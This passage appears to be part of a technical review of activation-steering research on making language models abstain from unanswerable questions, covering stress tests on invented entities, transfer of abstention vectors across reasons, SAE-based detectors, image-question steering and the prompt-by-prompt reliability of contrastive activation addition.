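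The stress test was larger and harder, with 115 questions. Sixty were about invented entities, half with obviously made-up names and half with plausible ones, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The other 55 were about real entities, including obscure ones and some whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu. The researchers fixed these categories before any steering.

| Questions | Measure | Unsteered | Rotated vector |
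|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented (30) | Abstained | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible but invented (30) | Abstained | 13% | 60% |
| Real, easy (25) | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Real, obscure (20) | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real, invented-sounding (10) | Correct | 60% | 60% |

On the plausible inventions, abstentions rose from 4 to 18 out of 30. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 25 to 68 percentage points for the increase, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain. Only one of the 55 real entities led to a needless abstention, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

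The test supports the claim that this vector helps Gemma abstain on less obvious inventions, but it doesn't show that the rotation is responsible, because Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated vector only with no steering. The unrotated detection direction had already reduced fabrication on other questions and might have done equally well here. Running the 115 questions at 0° and 90° would settle whether the rotation is responsible.

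It is also unclear whether all 60 invented entities were held out. Karvistan and the Treaty of Valmora appear both as examples from the stress test and in the list for the general set. The researchers used the general set in earlier steering experiments at the same strength. If they chose the strength on that set, these two entities were part of the tuning. Both directions also favour words that open an abstention, so repeating the test would require a strict rubric.

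There is less evidence from other models. In a test with 15 invented and 15 real entities, a steering strength of 5 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's abstention on the invented ones from 40% to 93%, with no abstentions on the real ones. Llama-3.2-1B already abstained on every invented entity, and a negative strength made it fabricate answers about 80% of them. The researchers selected the best strength for each model, apparently on the same questions. The steering was suppressed in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The method therefore transfers to some models but needs new tuning for each one.

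### Similar gaps on other tasks

An informal forum post describes a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, using about 3,400 questions. A linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained at similar rates on both (27% of answerable questions and 24% of unanswerable ones). This is weaker evidence than the two studies above, because a small judge model labelled the responses and a human checked only 15 of them. The two kinds of question also came from different sources, which may have made them easier to separate. The experiment involved no steering, so it does not show whether the probe's direction could change the model's behaviour.

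Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models along directions that detect errors, testing each on 500 TriviaQA questions at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. The edit may have done very little, since it affected one layer at one token position, and a perturbation large enough to change many answers would probably have made a few correct by luck. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of edit might succeed.

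Their measure, a count of corrected answers, is also too narrow for judging abstention. If steering had changed a wrong answer to "I don't know", that would still have counted as a failure to correct the error. Steering can't be expected to supply facts a model never learned, but it might help by stopping the model from guessing.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports both gains and losses from steering on a task where the model had to recognise hazardous cases. A probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The most effective steering method corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed but caused it to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Detection rose from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (45% to 56%). Counting only the corrections would overstate the gain by four cases. Both counts concern hazardous cases, so a full assessment would also need the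 change in false alarms on benign ones.

### The outcome table

A study of steered abstention should report how many answers were correct, how many were wrong and how many responses were abstentions, with and without steering, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. The stress test by Galeone and colleagues gives enough detail to construct such a table. It assumes that every response about an invented entity was either an abstention or a fabrication:

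| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: real entities (55) | 51 → 50 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 1 |
| Unanswerable: invented entities (60) | – | 44 → 20 | 16 → 40 |

The top row shows that the model was wrong about four real entities with invented-sounding names, and it apparently stayed wrong about all four when steered. The vector made it abstain more on invented entities but not on the real ones it got wrong, which the abstention rates don't show.

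Testing only unanswerable questions would leave out the top row. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes such a test, with 100 questions on which any response except an abstention counts as a hallucination. The paper describes this as a test of whether abstention is enforced, not of factual accuracy, and reports accuracy, hallucination and abstention on a separate set of 50 items.

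Gibberish should have its own column, and hedged answers can be counted separately within the correct and wrong columns. The study should also report how individual responses changed, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals. For example, if ten correct answers become abstentions and ten abstentions become correct answers, the totals stay the same.

Keeping the two rows separate lets readers apply the results to their own mix of questions. If 5% of a system's questions concerned invented entities, then at the rates in the table the vector would prevent about 20 fabrications per 1,000 questions and cause about 17 needless abstentions. If half did, it would prevent about 200 and cause about 9.

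## From one kind of unanswerable question to another

Ferrando and colleagues, Che and Li, and Galeone and colleagues tested steering on questions about unfamiliar or invented names. A model should also abstain when a question has several possible answers, rests on a false assumption or leaves out information the model needs. A vector computed from invented names should also work on ambiguous questions if the model uses one internal signal for all these cases. If it uses several, each reason for abstaining needs its own vector, or at least its own test.

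### Three reasons, three vectors

Itai and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of three reasons not to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They call all three abstention, although the third is usually called refusal.

Each matched pair started with a question from an existing dataset. A language model, Kimi-K3, found the words that determine whether the question should get an answer and replaced only those words.

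| Reason | Starting question | What Kimi-K3 changed | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A clear question | Removed a detail such as a year, or put in a name that several things share | 1,199 |
| Missing knowledge | A question about a real entity | Replaced the entity with an invented one of the same type | 767 |
| Harmful request | A harmful instruction | Replaced the action and its object with harmless ones | 377 |

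Automatic rules removed malformed pairs, and Kimi-K3 checked the rest. For ambiguity pairs, it had to confirm that one version had a single answer and the other had several. Kimi-K3 had also written the pairs, so some of its mistakes probably remain.

For each reason, the researchers used 64 pairs to compute the vector and 128 others to test it. They report a standard deviation over three sampling seeds, but every run used the same vector and questions, so the standard deviation measures only sampling noise.

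The researchers split the data by pair and don't mention keeping pairs with the same invented name together, so some names may appear in both the extraction set and the test set.

### Abstention rose on both kinds of question

Adding the vectors at a strength of 16 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B raised abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about invented entities. It also raised over-abstention for all three reasons, and Itai and colleagues describe abstention as excessive at moderate strengths and above. The model already refused every harmful request, so adding the harmful-request vector could only make it refuse the harmless requests in those pairs too.

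Subtracting the vectors made the model abstain less often for all three reasons. Before steering, the model said that the Eco Tough-Guys were not a recognised baseball team. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge vector, the model gave a date for the team's last no-hitter. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect in a single run.

The vectors evidently control how readily the model abstains. It is less clear how much they help it abstain on the right questions, because over-abstention rose too. The judge checked only whether the model abstained, so the accuracy of the remaining answers is unknown.

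The researchers describe no validation set, so they evidently used the test pairs to choose the layer for their strength curves, which probably inflates the peak. They could have used other pairs instead, since between 185 and 1,007 per reason were left over after extraction and testing.

Vectors computed from unmatched data, such as one dataset about fictional entities and another of ordinary search questions, had smaller effects than matched vectors for every reason and in both directions. Itai and colleagues attribute the gap to incidental differences between the two datasets, which is plausible. But all the tests used matched pairs, which gave the matched vectors an advantage because the test data was built the same way as their own. A fairer comparison would also test both kinds of vector on questions built in other ways, which they leave for future work.

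### Using one reason's vector on another

The same experiments include a direct test of transfer, because the researchers ran each vector on the test pairs for all three reasons:

| Vector computed from | Effect on ambiguous questions | Effect on missing knowledge | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Yes | Yes, on the abstention rate | No |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
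| Harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In one example, the unsteered model said that Pineworth was not a real country. With the ambiguity vector subtracted, it named a novelist as the author of Pineworth's national anthem. Subtracting the harmful-request vector similarly led the model to invent an actress when asked about a film character.

The three vectors overlap slightly. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. A random vector in this model typically has a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. Adding the harmful-request vector at a strength of 16 moves the activations by about 16 × 0.19, or 3, along the missing-knowledge direction. This figure is rough because the two vectors come from different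 layers. The matched vectors had noticeable effects even at low strengths, so the overlap could account for some of the transfer.

The cosine similarity between the two vectors can't explain why the harmful-request vector affected ambiguous questions but the ambiguity vector did not affect harmful requests, because it is the same in either order. One possible explanation is that the model's behaviour is more settled on some questions than on others. The model refused every harmful request before steering, perhaps by a wide margin, so a small push might change nothing there and still change its response to an ambiguous question.

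Because the missing-knowledge vector transfers to harmful requests, subtracting it to make a model say "I don't know" less often might also weaken the model's refusals. Itai and colleagues warn of this, so any test of reduced abstention should also check refusals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. So a vector might transfer because it makes the model more likely to decline any question, without making it better at noticing what is wrong with a question.

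### What the AbstentionBench judge counts

The scoring makes this possibility hard to rule out. Itai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge, with the prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for AbstentionBench. The prompt describes what counts as abstention for each kind of question, and some of the descriptions are generous:

- For an ambiguous question, the model can answer every possible reading.
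- For a question whose answer changes over time, it can give an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its training data.
- For a question with a false premise, it can say "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that".

The last rule matters most for transfer. Suppose the harmful-request vector makes the model answer a question about an invented novel with a stock refusal. The judge would probably count this as a correct abstention, although there is no sign that the model detected that the novel doesn't exist. A rubric that separates "I don't know" from "I can't help with that", as Che and Li's does, would show which had transferred. The published examples of transfer between reasons don't show what happens when researchers add a vector, because in all of them the researchers subtracted one.

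The result is more encouraging in at least one example where the steering vector matches the reason the question is unanswerable. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity vector added, it reasoned that there had been several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant, which is the right kind of abstention for an ambiguous question.

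### Six reasons instead of three

AbstentionBench covers more reasons than the three that Itai and colleagues studied. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstention was sometimes the right response, and added maths and science questions of their own. They sorted the resulting 20 datasets into six scenarios:

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
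| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
| Stale information | A fact that has changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma without an agreed answer |
| Missing context | A maths problem with the key figures removed |
| Unclear intent | A question that doesn't say which country it is about |

An unsteered model can be good at abstaining in one of these scenarios and bad at it in another. In tests of 20 models, most of them from 2024, abstention ranged from almost perfect on a set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions without the patient's details. No model was consistently better than the others. Newer models may be less uneven.

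Training can also improve one of these skills while weakening another. Kirichenko and colleagues tested saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The first two stages, fine-tuning on example responses and then on preferences between pairs of responses, improved abstention in most scenarios. But abstention on questions with missing context got worse, dropping sharply in the first stage. They suggest that the training data may have contained few examples of this kind. If ordinary training on many thousands of examples can leave such a gap, a vector computed from 64 pairs could easily leave one too.

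Models sometimes fail to abstain even when they have noticed the problem with a question. Two reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Two things might therefore transfer from one kind of question to another: the model's recognition that a question is unanswerable, and its tendency to act on that recognition.

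### Recognition across datasets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one set of answerable and unanswerable questions and tested them on others. They did not steer the model, so their results don't show whether steering along any of the detectors' directions would make it abstain.

They used a Gemma 2 chat model and SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. They built two kinds of detector from 2,000 questions in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. One was a linear probe on the full activations. The other used the single latent that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with a fitted scale and cut-off. On new SQuAD questions, the linear probe was right about 90% of the time and the best latents about 80%.

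They then applied the same detectors to four other datasets, with these results at the later of the two layers they studied:

| Dataset | Unanswerable example | How well the SQuAD detectors worked |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | "Where was the arrest?", after a passage that doesn't mention a place | A few latents matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question with a passage that doesn't answer it | The latents did badly |
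| Equations | The value of n × t, given n and u but not t | The probe and several latents did well |
| Celebrities | The age of a person with a randomly generated name | A few latents did well, the linear probe badly |

Heindrich and colleagues report in their summary that the latents' transfer ranged from almost random to better than that of the linear probes. The equations were easy at this layer but much harder at the earlier one, so the choice of layer could also determine whether a detector seemed to generalise.

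The failures don't mean that the model lacks the relevant information. For each dataset, Heindrich and colleagues found a latent that was more than 80% accurate on it, but the latents that worked on celebrities or yes/no questions were different from the ones that performed best on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single latent, so searching one dataset harder didn't help to find a general detector.

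Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways made little difference to either kind of detector. A researcher who tested only new wordings would have concluded that the detectors were robust and missed the failures on other kinds of question.

A vector added to every prompt can raise abstention across all questions without recognising which ones are unanswerable, but it also increases over-abstention. Recognition is essential when a detector decides whether to steer.

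Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested steering of this kind on harmless topics. The aim was to make a model abstain from questions about a topic such as rivers, including questions about particular rivers, while still answering questions about oceans. The method compares each question's activations with a vector for the topic and adds a refusal vector only if the two are similar enough. These are the abstention rates, in percent, with the share of questions about neighbouring and broader topics that the model still answered:

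| Model | The topic itself | Its sub-topics | Other topics answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.6 | 53.2 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.7 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.7 | 57.4 | 91.3 |

Abstention was 26 points lower on average for sub-topics than for the topics they belong to. The refusal vector is the same in both cases, so the likelier cause is the detector, which probably did not classify a question about the Nile as a question about rivers. With fine-tuning on examples, abstention fell by only 7 points, but Vasisht and colleagues had included sub-topics in the training data, so the comparison favours fine-tuning. They also scored responses mainly by matching phrases, although their scoring agreed with human labels on 93.8% of a sample of 934.

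### Steering abstention about images

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, combined detection and steering in models that answer questions about images. Most of their experiments used LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B. They wanted latents that were active when the model abstained for good reason, so they built a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs in which one of the four options was "Unanswerable". It contained 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones, made in four ways:

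- pairing the question with the wrong photograph
- asking about an object that isn't in the photograph
- adding a false assumption to the question
- removing the correct answer from the options.

The steering vector was built using only the questions that the unsteered model handled correctly. Latents were ranked by how much more active they were when the model chose "Unanswerable" than when it answered correctly, and ranked again by the reverse difference. The vector adds the decoder directions of the top three abstention latents and subtracts those of the top three answering latents.

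A gate adjusts the strength for each question. It takes the average activation u of the abstention latents at the last token of the prompt and converts it into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here τ is halfway between the average values of u on unanswerable and answerable questions in the photograph set, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. An average unanswerable question therefore gets 88% of the full strength and an average answerable one gets 12%. This should limit over-abstention, provided the latents detect that the new questions are unanswerable.

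### The setting changed with the benchmark

Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA on two benchmarks, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. They used the same questions about photographs to find latents for both, but chose the layer, strength and other settings separately for each benchmark. They made these choices on validation data, from a grid of 216 combinations, and selected layer 24 and a strength of 5 for UNK-VQA, and layer 16 and a strength of 2 for MM-UPD.

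Each layer has its own SAE, so the latents changed as well as the strength. The results therefore show that one source of examples and one selection procedure can produce useful vectors for two benchmarks, but not that a single fixed vector works on both. The strength alone made a large difference. At layer 16, raising it from 2 to 5 lowered the average MM-UPD score from 44.4% to 38.9%, barely above the unsteered 38.4%.

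UNK-VQA contains ordinary questions about images and altered versions that the image can't answer. These are the results, in percent:

| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Rejecting answers the model doubts | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
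| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

The instruction was to reply "unanswerable" if the image didn't contain the answer, and not to guess. With it, the model also abstained on answerable questions and got almost none of them right. Steering was much more selective, gaining 17 points on unanswerable questions and losing 6 on answerable ones. Steering randomly chosen latents gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6, so the choice of latents mattered.

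However, Dr. No's advantage over other methods is small. The third row of the table comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true and discarding answers that score too low. Its 95% interval (36.9 to 38.8) overlaps with Dr. No's (38.0 to 39.5). All these methods also start from a weak model, since guessing among four options would get 25% of the answerable questions right.

Hasanov and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the "Unanswerable" option and report a gain of 3.3 to 3.6 points in the harmonic mean for every wording. For "The image does not provide enough information", the reported gain doesn't match the accuracies they print. Correct answers fell from 32.9% to 25.6% and abstentions rose from 46.1% to 63.0%, so the harmonic mean fell from 38.4 to 36.4. Unless one of the printed figures is a mistake, steering made the balance worse with this wording.

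### An instruction that did better

MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a pair counts only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. A model that abstains on everything therefore scores zero. LLaVA's scores, in percent, were:

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unsteered | Instruction | Dr. No | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
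| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 52.5 |
| Mean | 38.4 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 49.2 |

Steering with the same layer, latents and strength improved the score for all three reasons, which is good evidence of transfer within this benchmark. The instruction did better than steering on two of the three and on average, though the 95% intervals for the averages overlap. The paper's text states that steering beat the instruction on all three, but its table contradicts this.

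The instruction was also at a disadvantage because it was a single wording, whereas steering had the best of 216 settings. On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, steering did beat the instruction, averaging 53.8% against 46.3% (36.8% unsteered). An instruction can evidently ruin scores on one benchmark and improve them on another, and neither method was better throughout.

Hasanov and colleagues suggest that steering worked best on questions that resembled those used to find the latents. This fits the result on questions that don't match their images, but it doesn't fully explain the weaker result on missing options, because a quarter of the unanswerable examples had been made by removing the correct option. The unsteered model may have rarely abstained on those examples, in which case the researchers would have discarded most of them before looking for latents.

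### From maths to other questions

The cleanest transfer test in *Dr. No* used only text. Hasanov and colleagues used SUM, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable maths problems, to find latents in Qwen3.5-2B and to choose the layer and steering strength. They kept all three fixed when they tested on four datasets from AbstentionBench. Three of these contain maths problems, and the fourth, MuSiQue, contains questions that require combining several facts from a text.

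On the three maths datasets, average abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while correct answers to answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 71.1 to 77.6, while the instruction gave 74.2. On MuSiQue, steering gave a slightly worse balance than no steering. The researchers suggest that the latents detect problems visible in the prompt, but a gap in a chain of facts may become apparent only as the model works through it.

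The scoring may make the maths results look better than they are. On unanswerable problems, the AbstentionBench judge counted expressions of doubt as abstention. On answerable problems, the judge only checked whether the answer matched the reference. A model that hedged every answer, for example by writing "I'm not certain, but the answer is 12", could therefore do well on both. Itai and colleagues avoided this problem by using the abstention judge for both kinds of question, so that needless doubt raised the over-abstention rate. The image benchmarks avoid it too, because the model has to pick an option.

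### Which transfers succeeded

These tests differ in how much the researchers kept fixed, which affects what a success means:

| Source | New questions | Kept fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Invented entities | Vector | Abstention changed |
| Ambiguous questions | Harmful requests | Vector | No effect |
| Invented entities | Ambiguous questions, harmful requests | Vector | Both changed |
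| SQuAD passages | Four other kinds of question | Detector; no steering | Mixed |
| A topic | Its sub-topics | Vectors and threshold | Abstention 26 points lower than on the topic |
| Altered photograph questions | UNK-VQA and MM-UPD | Examples and procedure | Better balance on both |
| Unanswerable maths | Other maths datasets | Vector and all settings | Better balance |
| Unanswerable maths | MuSiQue | Vector and all settings | Slightly worse balance |

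Itai and colleagues' vectors transferred between the most different reasons for abstaining, but the study measured a change in abstention, which a general push towards declining could produce. The maths vector was tested more strictly, because the researchers also counted correct answers. It passed on other maths problems but failed on the one dataset with a different kind of gap. A single failure on a small model is weak evidence that abstention can't transfer between reasons, but none of these studies shows that a fixed vector improves the balance between abstention and correct answers for a clearly different reason. Itai and colleagues' ambiguity vector would be a good candidate for such a test. Researchers could choose its layer and strength on the spare pairs, then check the model's answers on all six AbstentionBench scenarios.

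## Average effects, individual prompts and answer formats

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts. An average can rise even when steering moves a large share of the prompts in the wrong direction, so anyone who relies on a steering vector also needs to know how often that happens. The best evidence comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the most widely tested steering method. The studies below used it on traits such as short-sightedness and willingness to be corrected, but not on hedging.

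### The recipe and the steerability score

CAA computes a difference of means from multiple-choice questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, illustrates it with a question about short-sightedness. The model can have 100 dollars in a week (option A) or 10 dollars now (option B). The researcher runs the question through the model twice, once followed by "B", the short-sighted answer, and once followed by "A", and records the activations at the letter each time. The steering vector is the average difference over N such questions:

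v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, target answer) − h(question, other answer)]

Each difference reflects both the meanings of the two answers and the letters, A and B, that label them. Researchers therefore randomise which letter labels the target answer, so that the effect of the letters should cancel out in the average.

To test the vector, the researcher gives the steered model a new question without an answer and reads off the raw scores (logits) for the two letters:

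m = logit(target letter) − logit(other letter)

Raising m by 1 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the other letter by about 2.7. Like the first-token margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured, m has no sampling noise and reflects shifts too small to change the model's answer.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. If m rises steadily from −2 at a strength of −1 to +2 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector makes the target answer less likely.

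A dataset's slope is the average of its questions' slopes. In a dataset with a steerability of 1, every question could therefore have a slope of 1, or half could have a slope of 4 and the other half a slope of −2.

### Forty behaviours

Tan and colleagues ran the first large study of how steerability varies between individual prompts, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They used 40 datasets. Most contained 1,000 questions that a language model had written about one trait, such as a political view, a personality trait or a desire for power. They computed each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

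In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions. On questions about accepting a new, neutral goal, most values lay around a single high peak, while on questions about short-sightedness, they formed two separate clusters.

The share of negative slopes can be close to half for two reasons. A vector unrelated to the behaviour will shift m slightly up on some questions and down on others, more or less at random, so about half the slopes will be negative but small. A vector can also have a strong effect whose direction depends on the question, which produces two widely separated clusters of slopes. The share alone can't distinguish these cases, so a study should show the whole distribution. A shift in the wrong direction may leave the answer unchanged, for example if m falls from 5 to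 4.

Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets and got the same best layer for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer doesn't seem to be the reason. They suggest the model may not represent these behaviours as directions, or may represent what people consider one behaviour as several. Abstention could be a behaviour that the model represents as several.

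Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both models put the datasets in the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model.

### Steering towards a letter

Part of the variation comes from what Tan and colleagues call steerability bias, where a vector works better when the target answer has a particular letter or word. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through its effect on the behaviour and also pushes the model towards "A" by 3. Then m rises by 4 on questions where A is the target answer and falls by 2 where B is. If each letter is the target on half of the questions, the average change is +1, although half of the questions are anti-steerable.

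This bias differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which is present with or without steering and so doesn't affect the slope. It appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data. The preferred letter varied between datasets, while for "Yes" and "No" answers the bias was generally towards "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation in steerability in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

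The push towards a letter can be much stronger when the letters are not balanced. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. A vector built to favour "expected" should favour A if A now means "expected". If it still favours C, it has mostly captured the letter. These are the average changes in the scores over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors:

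| Meaning of A, B, C | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under all five of the other letter assignments, the effect of steering depended more on an answer's letter than on its meaning, and in two cases steering moved the model slightly away from the intended judgement. With the original letters, the effect looks like good control over the model's judgement. A small part of each vector, on average 15% of its squared length, produced 96% of the effect on the letters.

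This doesn't happen with every dataset. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test on whether everyday actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new assignments. To reduce the letters' influence on the original dataset, they also tried averaging vectors built under all six assignments. This reduced it in all four models, but in Mistral the letters still had slightly more influence than the meaning.

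A multiple-choice test of abstention has the same weakness if "I don't know" is always option D. Moving that answer between options and reporting the effect for each position would show whether a vector makes the model more likely to abstain or more likely to choose the letter D.

### When the surrounding prompt changed

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors kept working after adding a sentence to the prompt. They put the sentence either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, or at the start of the user's message. For the belief that nobody is watching the model, they used one such sentence to tell it that humans were watching.

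In two of the tests, the researchers computed the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts in which the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they computed the vector from prompts in which the system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and applied it to prompts in which the user's message did the opposite.

The steering vectors generalised fairly well to the changed prompts. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so vectors that worked well in one setting usually worked well in the other. But the average effect shrank, particularly in Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure this, since it would stay the same if every effect shrank by half. Some vectors also did much better or worse on the changed prompts than their original results suggested.

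To measure how much a vector loses, Tan and colleagues compared it with one computed from the new prompts themselves:

relative steerability = steerability of the old vector on the new prompts / steerability of the new vector on the new prompts

A value of 1 means that the old vector works as well as one made for the new prompts. Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt. Its correlation with the difference in behaviour was weak in Llama (−0.26) and moderate in Qwen (−0.46). This may be a problem for hedging, because Ji and colleagues computed their vector from prompts that told the model to hedge when uncertain. The vector might work less well on prompts without that instruction, where the model sounds more confident.

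These tests changed only the instructions around the questions, which still concerned the same trait and used the same multiple-choice format. The results therefore support transfer to new prompt wording, but provide little evidence about transfer to new topics or open-ended answers.

### Seven ways to build the vector

If a vector is unreliable, one obvious remedy is to build it from better prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried this with Llama-2-7B on 36 of the same kind of dataset. They varied three things in the training prompts:

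- whether the prompt ended with an answer
- whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour
- whether it included five example answers.

Prompts that end with an answer can include an instruction, examples, both or neither, which makes four kinds. Prompts without an answer need an instruction, examples or both to distinguish the two prompts in a pair, which makes three more. The researchers computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it at a strength of 1 on 500 others in the same format.

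All seven methods moved the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the rest. With every method, many test questions moved in the wrong direction. The share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. These shares aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because Braun and colleagues counted a question as anti-steerable if m fell at a single strength, whereas Tan and colleagues used the slope of m across seven strengths.

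The seven methods produced quite different vectors from the same questions, with cosines ranging from 0.07, which is almost a right angle, to 0.86. Two such vectors can still have the same effect if they share a small component that produces it. Suppose both contain the same effective component of length 1, and each also contains an irrelevant component of length 3, with the two irrelevant components at right angles to each other and to the effective one. The cosine between the vectors is then 0.1. A vector that works may therefore be mostly irrelevant to the behaviour, and the irrelevant part could still have side effects on other prompts.

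### When the individual differences disagree

Changing the prompts made little difference, so Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. They measured the cosine similarity between each training question's activation difference and the final steering vector. In datasets where these similarities were high, steering had a larger average effect and fewer questions were anti-steerable.

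A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why. It assumes that m for each question rises when the activation moves along that question's own difference and falls when it moves the other way. The change in m is then the dot product of the difference and the steering vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

| Question | Differences that agree | Cosine with mean | Change in m | Differences that disagree | Cosine with mean | Change in m |
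|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | +1 | (4, 1) | 0.97 | +4 |
| 2 | (1, −0.2) | 0.98 | +1 | (4, −1) | 0.97 | +4 |
| 3 | (1, 0.4) | 0.93 | +1 | (−2, 2) | −0.71 | −2 |
| 4 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | +1 | (−2, −2) | −0.71 | −2 |
| Mean | (1, 0) | 0.95 | +1 | (1, 0) | 0.13 | +1 |

Both datasets give the same steering vector, (1, 0), and the same average effect, +1. Steering works on every question in the first dataset but fails on half of those in the second, where (1, 0) is a compromise between questions that need to move in different directions.

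Under this assumption, the average effect on the training questions can never be negative. If d₁ to d_N are the individual differences and v is their mean, then:

average change in m = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ · v) = v · v = |v|²

A squared length is never negative, so almost any set of differences will produce a positive average, even if they point in very different directions. The calculation simplifies how a real model responds, and new questions may differ from the training ones, but it shows why a positive average is weak evidence that a vector is reliable.

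The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two means. On datasets that were easy to steer, the two groups clustered tightly around their means. On datasets that were hard to steer, they overlapped. The measure of separation is:

d′ = distance between the means / √(average of the two variances)

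If both groups are normally distributed with means 2 apart, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of the activations lie closer to the other group's mean. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do.

A model may distinguish the two answers even when d′ is low. Braun illustrates a case in which the groups overlap along the line between their means but separate well along a line at a different angle. That second line wouldn't necessarily be a better steering direction, since Galeone and colleagues found that a direction that detects well can steer badly.

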